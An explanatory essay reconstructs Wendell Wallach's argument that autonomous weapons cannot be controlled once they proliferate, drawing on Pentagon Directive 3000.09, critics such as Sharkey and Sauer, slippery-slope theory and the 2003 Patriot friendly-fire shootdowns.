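# The argument that robotic weapons cannot be predicted or controlled once they spread

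## What the argument says and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries that build such weapons usually promise to keep them under control. Wendell Wallach, an American writer on the ethics of technology, and others argue that even sincere promises cannot keep robotic warfare as a whole under control.

The argument starts from the point that even if a military tests its autonomous weapons thoroughly, trains its officers well and keeps every promise it has made about them, those promises cover only its own weapons. Other states will acquire similar weapons, and so will armed groups, meaning organised fighting forces outside a state's military, such as insurgencies, militias and cartels. Some will skip the testing or use the weapons recklessly. The careful military then has a reason to field faster and more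 autonomous weapons, and its rivals have a reason to do the same. Each step towards robotic warfare makes further steps likely, and nobody can predict or control where they end.

Wallach ran computer consulting firms before he turned to ethics, and he was for years a scholar at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. The most compact statement of the argument is a passage from his book *A Dangerous Master* that appears in Salon's *Killer robots are coming next* (2015). In it, he calls robotic warfare a slippery slope whose end point "can neither be predicted nor fully controlled". According to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, raised a related worry in an open letter, warning that low cost and ease of use would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

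### Three autonomous weapons

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives nearly the same definition. The ICRC promotes humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which among other things protects civilians during war. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and some autonomous weapons have no computer at all.

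A landmine is the clearest case, because the soldier who buries it chooses only the location and nobody chooses the victim. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, although the American directive does not apply to them.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles. It can open fire well before a sailor could decide to. Militaries generally use such guns under the supervision of an operator who can cancel or suspend an attack.

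Many drones that pick their own targets are loitering munitions, explosive drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, looks for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a newer example, the Russian V2U. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to find, choose and strike a target without an operator. Such reports are hard for outsiders to verify. After a 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this.

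All of these weapons work from what the ICRC calls a target profile, a general description that a sensor can match, such as a weight, a heat signature, the shape of a vehicle or a radar signal. The user sets the profile and activates the weapon, and the surroundings then determine what it strikes, when and where. A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an officer is therefore not an autonomous weapon, however sophisticated its guidance, and neither is software that recommends targets to a human commander. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls selecting the target the "definitional core".

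The boundary is less clear when people choose a group of targets. Governments discuss this issue under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, their expert group understood that a human makes the choice when the attackers have identified a particular formation, but not when the system picks from a class of objects. Under that distinction, a human has chosen "that tank column" but not "any tank". Just Security describes a case that doesn't fit easily into either category. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether anyone has chosen those targets.

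Some governments have set a different threshold for autonomy. At the UN talks in 2016, the British delegation treated anything short of near-human capability as merely automated, which would exclude the mine, the Phalanx and the drone.

### Human control

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. For example, the crews of American drones over Afghanistan and Pakistan decided from thousands of miles away that a legitimate target was in sight and authorised the missile. With a human on the loop, as with the Phalanx, the weapon can attack on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a landmine, no person approves the attack or watches to stop it.

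The same machine can operate in either mode. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. In the book passage that Salon published, Wallach writes that an autonomous weapon may differ from one that waits for a person to act by only a switch or a few lines of code, which a military could easily hide from an inspector. His *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017) describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to many, if not all, weapons.

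The American standard for autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately flexible. The United States does not insist on a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy.

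Campaigners for a ban prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Roughly, it means that people must have enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. How much is enough is still disputed. Wallach (2023), in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?*, credits the phrase to the advocacy group Article 36 and recalls that by 2016 every party to the UN talks was using it, though they meant very different things by it. Some thought it was enough for a commander to give the kill order in advance, while others wanted a person involved at the moment of the attack.

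Wallach uses an example to show why the choice between the weaker and stronger readings of meaningful human control matters. A commander loads a walking robot with explosives and sends it to the coordinates of a military outpost, which becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. Under the weaker reading, the commander's advance order counts as enough control, and the robot blows up the hospital. The stronger reading requires someone to look at the site before the explosives go off.

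A control assurance is a military's promise, backed by testing, review and command rules, that its weapons will act only as intended. The American directive is one example. It requires most new autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before formal development and another before they enter service.

### Unreliable, unpredictable, unstoppable

People who call autonomous weapons uncontrollable may have quite different faults in mind, and the remedies differ too.

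An unreliable weapon fails at its job some of the time. A ship's gun, for example, might miss one incoming missile in ten. If trials have established that figure, the captain knows what to expect and can plan around it, perhaps by fitting a second gun. Better engineering and more testing usually help.

A weapon is unpredictable when its user cannot say beforehand what it will do in the conditions it will meet. This can happen even when the weapon is working properly. Wallach lists several causes in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Reasonable tests of a complex system are never exhaustive. Every software fix can change the system's behaviour and require new tests. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment may no longer run the program that the testers examined. He also notes that machine learning can make a system more accurate at a particular task but less predictable overall,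 so reliability can improve while predictability declines.

Wallach draws on Charles Perrow, who coined the term "normal accident" for a failure that complex, tightly linked systems produce even when nobody makes a mistake. The standard example is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. If Perrow is right, a weapon with sound parts and a competent crew can still do something nobody expected.

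People understand how a landmine works, but no one knows in advance whom it will kill. The ICRC treats understanding a weapon and predicting what it will strike as separate problems. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose workings and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and compares firing one to firing blind. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on the kinds of target, the area and the duration of use, so that a commander can judge every possible strike in advance.

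An unstoppable weapon is one that its user cannot call off. Cruise missiles come close, since commanders can do little or nothing to change the impact after launch. But people choose where a cruise missile will strike, so it can be unstoppable without being autonomous or especially unpredictable. The V2U is a harder case because, if it works as reported, it keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut the radio link, and an operator who spots a mistake cannot stop it. A human on the loop can stop the weapon only while the link holds and there is time to act.

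The Pentagon's directive addresses each fault with realistic tests, analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" and clear procedures for switching a system off. But its glossary uses the word "failure" for software errors, jamming, human mistakes and unforeseen battlefield situations, which makes it easy to talk as if one remedy would work for all of them.

In his slippery slope argument, Wallach claims that nobody can predict or control the course of robotic warfare once many states and groups take part in it. This could still be true even if every gun and drone in one navy were reliable, predictable and easy to stop.

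### More autonomy and more owners

Robotic warfare can advance within a single military as people move from steering a weapon to approving its attacks, then to watching it, and finally to having no role in its operation. The United States is a current example. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to "responsibly accelerate" its use of AI in warfighting and to review the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

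It can also advance through proliferation, which is the spread of a weapon, or the means to make it, to more states and groups. Wallach expects this to happen quickly with autonomous weapons, because smaller countries and armed groups with limited resources can use software and components that technology companies developed for civilian customers. A group that already flies drones may need only new software.

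The two developments can happen separately. A military could automate heavily and share nothing, and remotely piloted drones could reach a hundred countries with a person approving every strike. But each development may drive the other. Human Rights Watch (2012) predicted that as other nations developed full autonomy, the United States would "feel compelled to stay ahead". Wallach similarly expects that once some country fields even a primitive autonomous drone, the United States and its NATO allies will take that as a reason to seek superiority in the whole class of weapons.

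The argument depends on proliferation. If one military held all the world's autonomous weapons, a good enough assurance that it could control them would fully answer the argument. The only dispute would be over the quality of its testing and command, and engineers could in principle settle much of it. Wallach has doubts about the Pentagon's ability to police itself, but his main point holds without them. He is willing to grant that the leading powers mean what they say about control, but he argues that they have no way to make anyone else exercise the same control.

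### The slope and its tests

This is a slippery-slope argument, which opposes a first step because it makes later, worse steps likely. Teachers use one when they refuse a late essay. One essay a day late does no harm, but if the teacher accepts it, other students will expect the same treatment, and soon students will stop treating the deadline as binding. The student may promise never to be late again, and may keep that promise, but it does not bind the rest of the class. In Wallach's version, the first step is a military's move into autonomous weapons, and imitation and rivalry then lead everyone to go further.

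The argument depends on how well its steps connect, and the history of weapons bears on each connection. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, the assurance that prompted Wallach's reply, is a test case for the premise that a promise of control covers only the military that makes it. In 2003 the American Patriot, a well-tested air-defence system, shot down friendly aircraft, which is a test case for the premise that even a careful military cannot fully foresee what its weapons will do.

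Three cases bear on proliferation. The history of armed drones shows whether, and how fast, a weapon that began with a few states spreads to many. Armed groups' use of drones tests the claim that the weapons also spread beyond governments, to users who have given no assurance to anyone. Weapons built with commercial AI and chips test whether autonomy itself, not just the aircraft, is cheap and available enough to spread in the same way.

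The war between Russia and Ukraine tests the premise that rivalry pushes each side to give weapons more autonomy than it would otherwise choose. The argument's last step is the claim that nobody will be able to govern the weapons that result. Landmines and chemical weapons are some evidence against this claim, since states restricted both after they had already spread. The CCW talks that ended in November 2026 test the claim more directly because they dealt with autonomous weapons.

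## The Pentagon's 2012 directive and Wallach's reply

On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09, which set out how the Pentagon would develop, test and use autonomous weapons. Two days earlier Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had called for an international ban on such weapons. Wallach read the directive as an attempt to calm this kind of public worry, but thought it missed the main danger.

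### What the directive required

The 2012 text of the Department of Defense divided weapons into those that could go through the ordinary approval process and those that needed a special review. Three classes took the ordinary route:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed vehicles, ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks and do not select humans as targets
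- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

Any other autonomous weapon needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development began, they had to check that the weapon would finish its attacks within the time its commander intended and, if it could not, would stop or ask for instructions. They also had to see a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. Before the weapon entered service, they looked at the test results, the training of its operators and a full legal review. Engineers had to retest the software after every later change, in case it had damaged a safety feature.

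The directive did not define its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, pointed out that officials might decide that the appropriate level in some circumstances was none.

In cases of urgent military need, the reviewing officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive every requirement except the legal review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. It is unclear whether nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did.

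### The 2023 version and the 2026 orders

The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, called the new text "a clarification, not a major change". Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, described the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as the first major update since 2012.

The two texts are similar. Both include the two-stage review, and the Arms Control Association, an American research group, noted that the new one still did not explain "appropriate levels of human judgment". But some details became stricter. The new text requires weapons that use AI to comply with five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Designers must make sure that a weapon operates only within the area and time its commander intended. A weapon that has passed review needs another review if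 its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

Other details became looser. The exemption from senior review for supervised weapons now covers those defending uncrewed vehicles as well as crewed ones. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct one. The 2012 text also prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from starting to choose its own targets if its radio link failed. The 2023 text drops that sentence but requires senior review for a weapon with any autonomous mode, unless another exemption applies.

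The most telling change is a small one in what the Pentagon says testing and training will achieve. In 2012 it wrote that they would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, and in 2023 that they would provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The new glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. This is more realistic, but the Pentagon's assurance of control is now openly a promise of low risk, and a low risk can add up across many weapons and many owners.

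President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that ordered a revision of the directive. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the memorandum also reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements for military AI. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. That deadline has passed, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

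Congress has meanwhile begun to put parts of the policy into law. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Secretary of Defense must now notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a more ambitious draft, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would write the whole review process into law and require a way for operators to stop a weapon, records of how the weapon chose its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. But the draft also calls for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. In late October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use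 of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

A statute would be harder to undo than a policy that a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite within 90 days, but it would not apply to other countries' weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in drone warfare abroad. The directive also allows exports under the usual procedures, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

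### What Wallach replied

Wallach (2013) replied to the directive in *Terminating the Terminator*, published ten weeks after Carter signed it. He accepted that military planners wanted to keep warfare under human control. His main objection was that there was "no basis for assuming" that other countries and armed groups would do the same. He added that the directive did nothing to limit an arms race and might promote one. If the United States felt it had to acquire each new weapon before its potential enemies did, it could end up leading the race.

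Wallach counted eight places where the directive mentions failures that could lead to unintended attacks or "loss of control of the system". Several of these specify loss of control "to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy or a hacker takes over the weapon. Wallach had a much larger worry, that people could lose control over the course of warfare. A military could prevent every such takeover without making progress on that problem.

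Wallach also doubted that the Pentagon would keep its promise under pressure. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had authorised new drones before the military had fully tested them, and the directive's waiver clause formally allows much the same kind of decision. In *A Dangerous Master*, the 2015 book that Salon excerpted, Wallach argued that a department whose job is to win wars will compromise on other things, including its own oversight of robots. He called this one of two "core problems" with the directive, the other being the conduct of everyone else.

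In the book, Wallach introduced the phrase "slippery slope" through the film *The Terminator*, which he called science fiction that appeals to a "powerful intuition". He did not lay out the steps of the slope there, so readers have to piece them together from his other remarks. The phrase does not appear in the 2013 essay.

In April 2016 Wallach told delegates at the UN talks why complex weapons sometimes behave unexpectedly. He concluded in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017) that nobody could effectively keep autonomous weapons from armed groups. He also observed that only a few states can afford to test complex systems properly. If so, later owners may well be less careful than the first, even with good intentions.

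At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, manufacturers promised thorough testing, and generals promised that accountable commanders would stay in charge. Wallach told the audience that meaningful human control of autonomous weapons "appears impossible". This was a stronger position than he had taken ten years earlier, when he was willing to suppose, at least for the sake of argument, that a careful military might control them. If he is right, the United States could not meaningfully control its own autonomous weapons, even if no other country ever acquired any.

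To show how small risks get overlooked, he imagined a commander who launches an autonomous drone to save lives. The commander believes the drone has an 87% chance of success and a 13% chance of failure, but does not know about a 1% chance that it will escalate the fighting. One launch might be a reasonable gamble, but if the risks are independent, a hundred launches carry about a 63% chance of at least one escalation.

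### The argument in numbered premises

Wallach never set the argument out formally. Put together from his texts, it runs as follows:

1. A leading military can keep its own autonomous weapons under control (granted for the sake of argument).
2. Other states and armed groups do not have to control theirs equally well.
3. Autonomy is a feature that they can add cheaply to ordinary weapons, using civilian software and parts.
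4. When a leading military adopts autonomous weapons, others imitate it, and the leader then goes further to stay ahead.
5. When many such weapons interact, events outrun human control.
6. Therefore, the leading military's assurances do not settle the risk.

The first three premises are enough for the conclusion. If other states and groups can acquire the weapons and need not be careful with them, the leader's promises do not reduce the risk they pose. This would be true even if nobody had ever imitated the United States and the number of owners never grew, so the argument does not depend on a slippery slope.

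Premises 4 and 5 support the bolder claims that the leader makes matters worse by taking the first step and that nobody will be able to govern the result. Many readers will find the modest conclusion obvious but doubt the bolder claims, so it helps to assess the conclusion separately from those claims.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one careful state has a 0.1% chance each year of a grave failure with its autonomous weapons, such as an attack that starts a war by mistake, and that twenty other states each have a 1% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 21 states avoid a grave failure that year is 0.999 × 0.99²⁰, or about 81.7%, so the chance of at least one is about 18.3%.

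| Situation | Chance of at least one grave failure in a year |
|---|---|
| One careful state, twenty others | 18.3% |
| The careful state achieves perfect control | 18.2% |
| The twenty others halve their risk | 9.6% |
| Twenty more states acquire the weapons, at 1% each | 33.2% |

Perfect control by the careful state barely changes the total risk, because almost all of it comes from the others. The total depends mainly on how many of them there are and how careful they are. If the careful state has money to spend on safety, it might do more good by helping others test their weapons than by improving its own.

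The 18.3% figure assumes that the twenty states' failures are independent. If all twenty bought the same flawed software, and it failed everywhere or nowhere, the chance of at least one failure would drop to about 1.1%, but that failure would involve twenty countries at once. The states may also influence one another. A careful leader might set an example that makes the others safer, or its new weapons might frighten them into taking less care. Both would change the 1% figures, which the calculation treats as fixed.

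The example also assumes that every grave failure is equally bad. If the careful state owns most of the world's autonomous weapons, or the most destructive ones, its 0.1% could matter far more than it appears to in the table. This is probably the best reason to keep caring about the Pentagon's own standards.

Finally, weapons from two different states could each work as designed and still cause a disaster when they meet. Among 21 states there are 210 possible pairs, and 190 of them do not include the careful state.

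### Sharkey, Sauer and Dawes

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who helped found the campaign against these weapons, centres his case on such encounters. In *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (Scientific American, 2020), he describes two booksellers who used automatic pricing on Amazon in April 2011. Each program raised its price in response to the other, and within a week an out-of-print book about flies that usually sold for around $50 had reached $23,698,655.93. Both programs were simple and predictable, but neither seller knew the other's rule.

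Sharkey expects the same problem when autonomous weapons fight each other, because each side will keep its algorithms secret. He accuses the Pentagon of overlooking this in its directive, which is a little harsh, since the directive does require tests against enemies who adapt. But American testers can only guess at an enemy's code, so their tests may leave out important behaviour. Sharkey imagines a war in 2040 that starts when a sensor fault causes a Russian robot tank to shoot down an airliner. NATO's machines respond within seconds, and after 22 minutes the leaders on both sides still do not know how the fighting began.

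In this scenario both armies could have followed every rule in Directive 3000.09. Sharkey's version of the argument would therefore still hold if every state adopted the American standards, but much of Wallach's 2013 objection would not. Sharkey's evidence is weak, however, because a runaway book price is very different from a war. A simple price ceiling would have stopped the booksellers' programs, and engineers can similarly limit a weapon's range, ammunition and running time. Commanders might not accept tight limits, though, because a swarm that stops early may lose the battle.

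Sauer, a German political scientist, shares the worry about interactions and cites the costly surprises that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets, but he puts more weight on imitation. He wrote in 2016 that a technologically leading country that fielded autonomous weapons would "certainly prompt others to follow". He added that the race had arguably already begun, because some American and British missiles could choose targets in the last part of their flight.

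Sauer also argued that militaries had a selfish reason to slow this slide by keeping people involved, because autonomous weapons might destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. He thought governments could still prevent the outcome if they found the political will.

James Dawes, an American scholar of human rights, relies more on history. In *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (Common Dreams, 2021), he notes that militaries assume they can contain their autonomous weapons, and replies that "weapons spread." He expects manufacturers to sell cheap autonomous weapons that eventually reach terrorists and other groups outside government control. He also expects states to compete to build more destructive ones, perhaps with chemical or nuclear warheads.

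The first route needs only sellers looking for customers, so it can happen even if no one imitates the Pentagon. The second depends on rivalry between governments. A treaty between the major powers might slow the spread caused by rivalry but do little about sales.

Nuclear weapons are one exception to Dawes's rule about history. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine states have them. But they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. In his book, Wallach contrasted them with robotic weapons, which he predicted would be relatively easy to build. How far a weapon spreads seems to depend on what it takes to make one, so the case for premise 3 has to rest on the cost and availability of autonomy itself.

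### Is the slope sound?

Slippery-slope arguments have a bad reputation, partly because people often use them to predict disaster without explaining how it would happen. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, defended some of them in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). In his account, a slope exists when one person's decision makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision that person opposes. The later decision need not be certain, but it is useful to ask what mechanism connects it to the first.

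Several of Volokh's mechanisms could apply to autonomous weapons. A first step can make the next one cheaper. If a city installs cameras to watch traffic, it can later track people at less cost. Similarly, American military research could produce software that companies sell to allies or adapt for civilian products. A first step can also change attitudes, and other governments may find autonomous weapons more acceptable once a leading democracy uses them. And people tend to tolerate small changes, such as a software update that lets a drone finish an attack after it loses contact with its operator.

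Volokh was mainly concerned with voters, legislators and judges in one legal system. Rival states may instead follow one another out of fear. In March 2016 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in areas such as cyber warfare where events move faster than people can react. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines", and would then have to decide how to compete. Work was describing premise 4 as an official of one of the competing states, although in his version the rival takes the first step.

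Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday reasoning, set out a stricter pattern in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (2015). Someone takes a first step, and something drives them to take more. They pass through a grey area where they lose the ability to stop, though nobody can say exactly at what point, and they end in disaster. Walton thought such an argument could be reasonable, but that a critic may ask for evidence for each step.

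Wallach's argument fits part of Walton's pattern well. If only a switch or a few lines of code separate a supervised drone from an autonomous one, the grey area is wide. But in Walton's pattern, the person who takes the first step is the one who can no longer stop. The Pentagon could cancel its own programmes at any time, but it never had the power to cancel anyone else's.

Three of the premises are causal claims that need evidence. Premise 3 is about cost and skill, and a study of what armed groups and poorer states have built could test it. Premise 5 needs evidence that weapons from different makers interact in ways commanders cannot stop in time.

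Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If other countries build autonomous weapons after the United States does, they may be copying it or acting for their own reasons, such as enemy jamming or a shortage of soldiers. Israel had the Harpy about twenty years before the Pentagon wrote its directive. Sharkey blames the Pentagon for setting off the race in the mid-2000s, but the order of events cannot prove that on its own.

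A slippery slope can also be less likely than it feels, even when each step is likely. If it has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the bottom is only about 41%. That would still be more than enough reason to worry about an outcome as serious as an uncontrolled war.

Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension. If autonomy is too cheap for anyone to stop its spread, American restraint would not achieve much, because other states and groups would acquire the weapons anyway. A defender of the Pentagon could accept the first three premises and conclude that the United States should build the best autonomous weapons it can, along with defences against everyone else's. The case for restraint is stronger if the spread depends more on American choices, but the spread then looks less inevitable.

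Wallach proposes a ban that would apply to everyone. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* he admits that some states and groups would break it, probably more often than they have broken the bans on chemical and biological weapons. He still thinks a ban would slow the arms race, and points out that when Iraq and Syria violated those earlier bans, other states did not respond by adopting the weapons.

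## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of testing

The record of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, suggests that Wallach may have conceded too much in supposing that a leading military can control its own autonomous weapons. The US Army had operated the Patriot for about twenty years before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Within two weeks of the invasion, Patriot missiles had destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams of Britain's Royal Air Force and Nathan White of the US Navy.

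A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer classifies each object the radar detects. Crews can run the system in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies where mistakes are more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army reversed that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew too fast for people to handle each step.

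### Three incidents in eleven days

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, apparently heading straight for them. Their equipment sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired, having had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

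The computer had done what its programmers told it to do. They had written a very broad description of anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado matched it. The British inquiry found several other causes:

- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
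- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about the wider air traffic.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification signals that could have revealed a friendly aircraft.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the other signal, had a fault that its crew did not know about.

US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). How long the crew had to decide is also in some doubt. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. A minute might be enough to call another unit, but ten seconds leaves little time to do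 more than accept or reject the computer's answer.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

The Navy jet, an F/A-18, was shot down near Karbala on 2 April. In Hawley's account, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a battery fired. Then electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to White's jet instead.

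Central Command gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, whereas Central Command announced that nobody deserved discipline.

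Both accounts weaken the case for making a weapon safe by adding checks. If Hawley is right, a precaution introduced after one accident helped cause the next. If Central Command is right, three teams checked one another and all made the same mistake. The teams may not have been independent, because Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks (Ding 2024, *Machine Failing*).

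### Rare errors and crowded skies

The Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

The Patriot looks more dangerous when its errors are counted per engagement than per flight. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Ding counts three in 12 (25%) because he includes the F-16 incident. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30-day campaign, so the Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate per flight meant that a large share of the launches were mistakes.

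An error this rare is hard to detect in testing. If each friendly flight carries the same independent risk, testers would need about 61,400 flights without a mistaken launch to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 20,500. That is 50% more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign. Simulations can supply many of these flights, but only if the simulated radars, codes and crews fail in the same ways as real ones.

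Tests can also be too easy. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which carried the highly automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Weeks later, congressional auditors reported on how the Navy had tested Aegis. Ding recounts that crews in the sea trials could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of each mock attack.

### What the Army already knew

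The Patriot's worst faults were already known, however. Operational tests had shown that its computer could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The friend-or-foe equipment had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

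Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, an investigator told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Testers had found important faults that a more careful army could have acted on, which weakens the shootdowns as evidence that complex weapons are inherently unpredictable. But they are good evidence against relying on a military's assurances, because one of the world's richest armies had the warnings and still sent the weapon to war.

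Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors traditionally receive a fixed list of requirements, build the system and let soldiers try it near the end, when major changes are expensive. He points to another Patriot failure, in February 1991, when a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a fix, but had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough without restarting it for the error to matter.

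After 2003, the Army gave crews practice with incidents like those in Iraq and taught them to question the computer's classifications. But when it tested a major software upgrade a few years later, Hawley found that similar friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he wrote that they still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

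In his theory of normal accidents, Perrow attributes such failures to systems whose parts interact in ways that are hard to follow and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. Fast-spreading trouble requires strict central orders, but unusual combinations of faults require people on the spot who are free to improvise. Perrow concluded that no organisation could fully do both, so accidents would eventually happen.

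A false alarm in 1979 illustrates the idea. Someone had put training data into American missile-warning computers, and a circuit at a ground station briefly failed at the same time. The computers reported a huge Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

Supporters of high-reliability theory are more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centres, where people do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They credit this record to habits such as studying small errors before they become large ones, deferring to experienced staff whatever their rank, and moving authority up or down as the situation requires.

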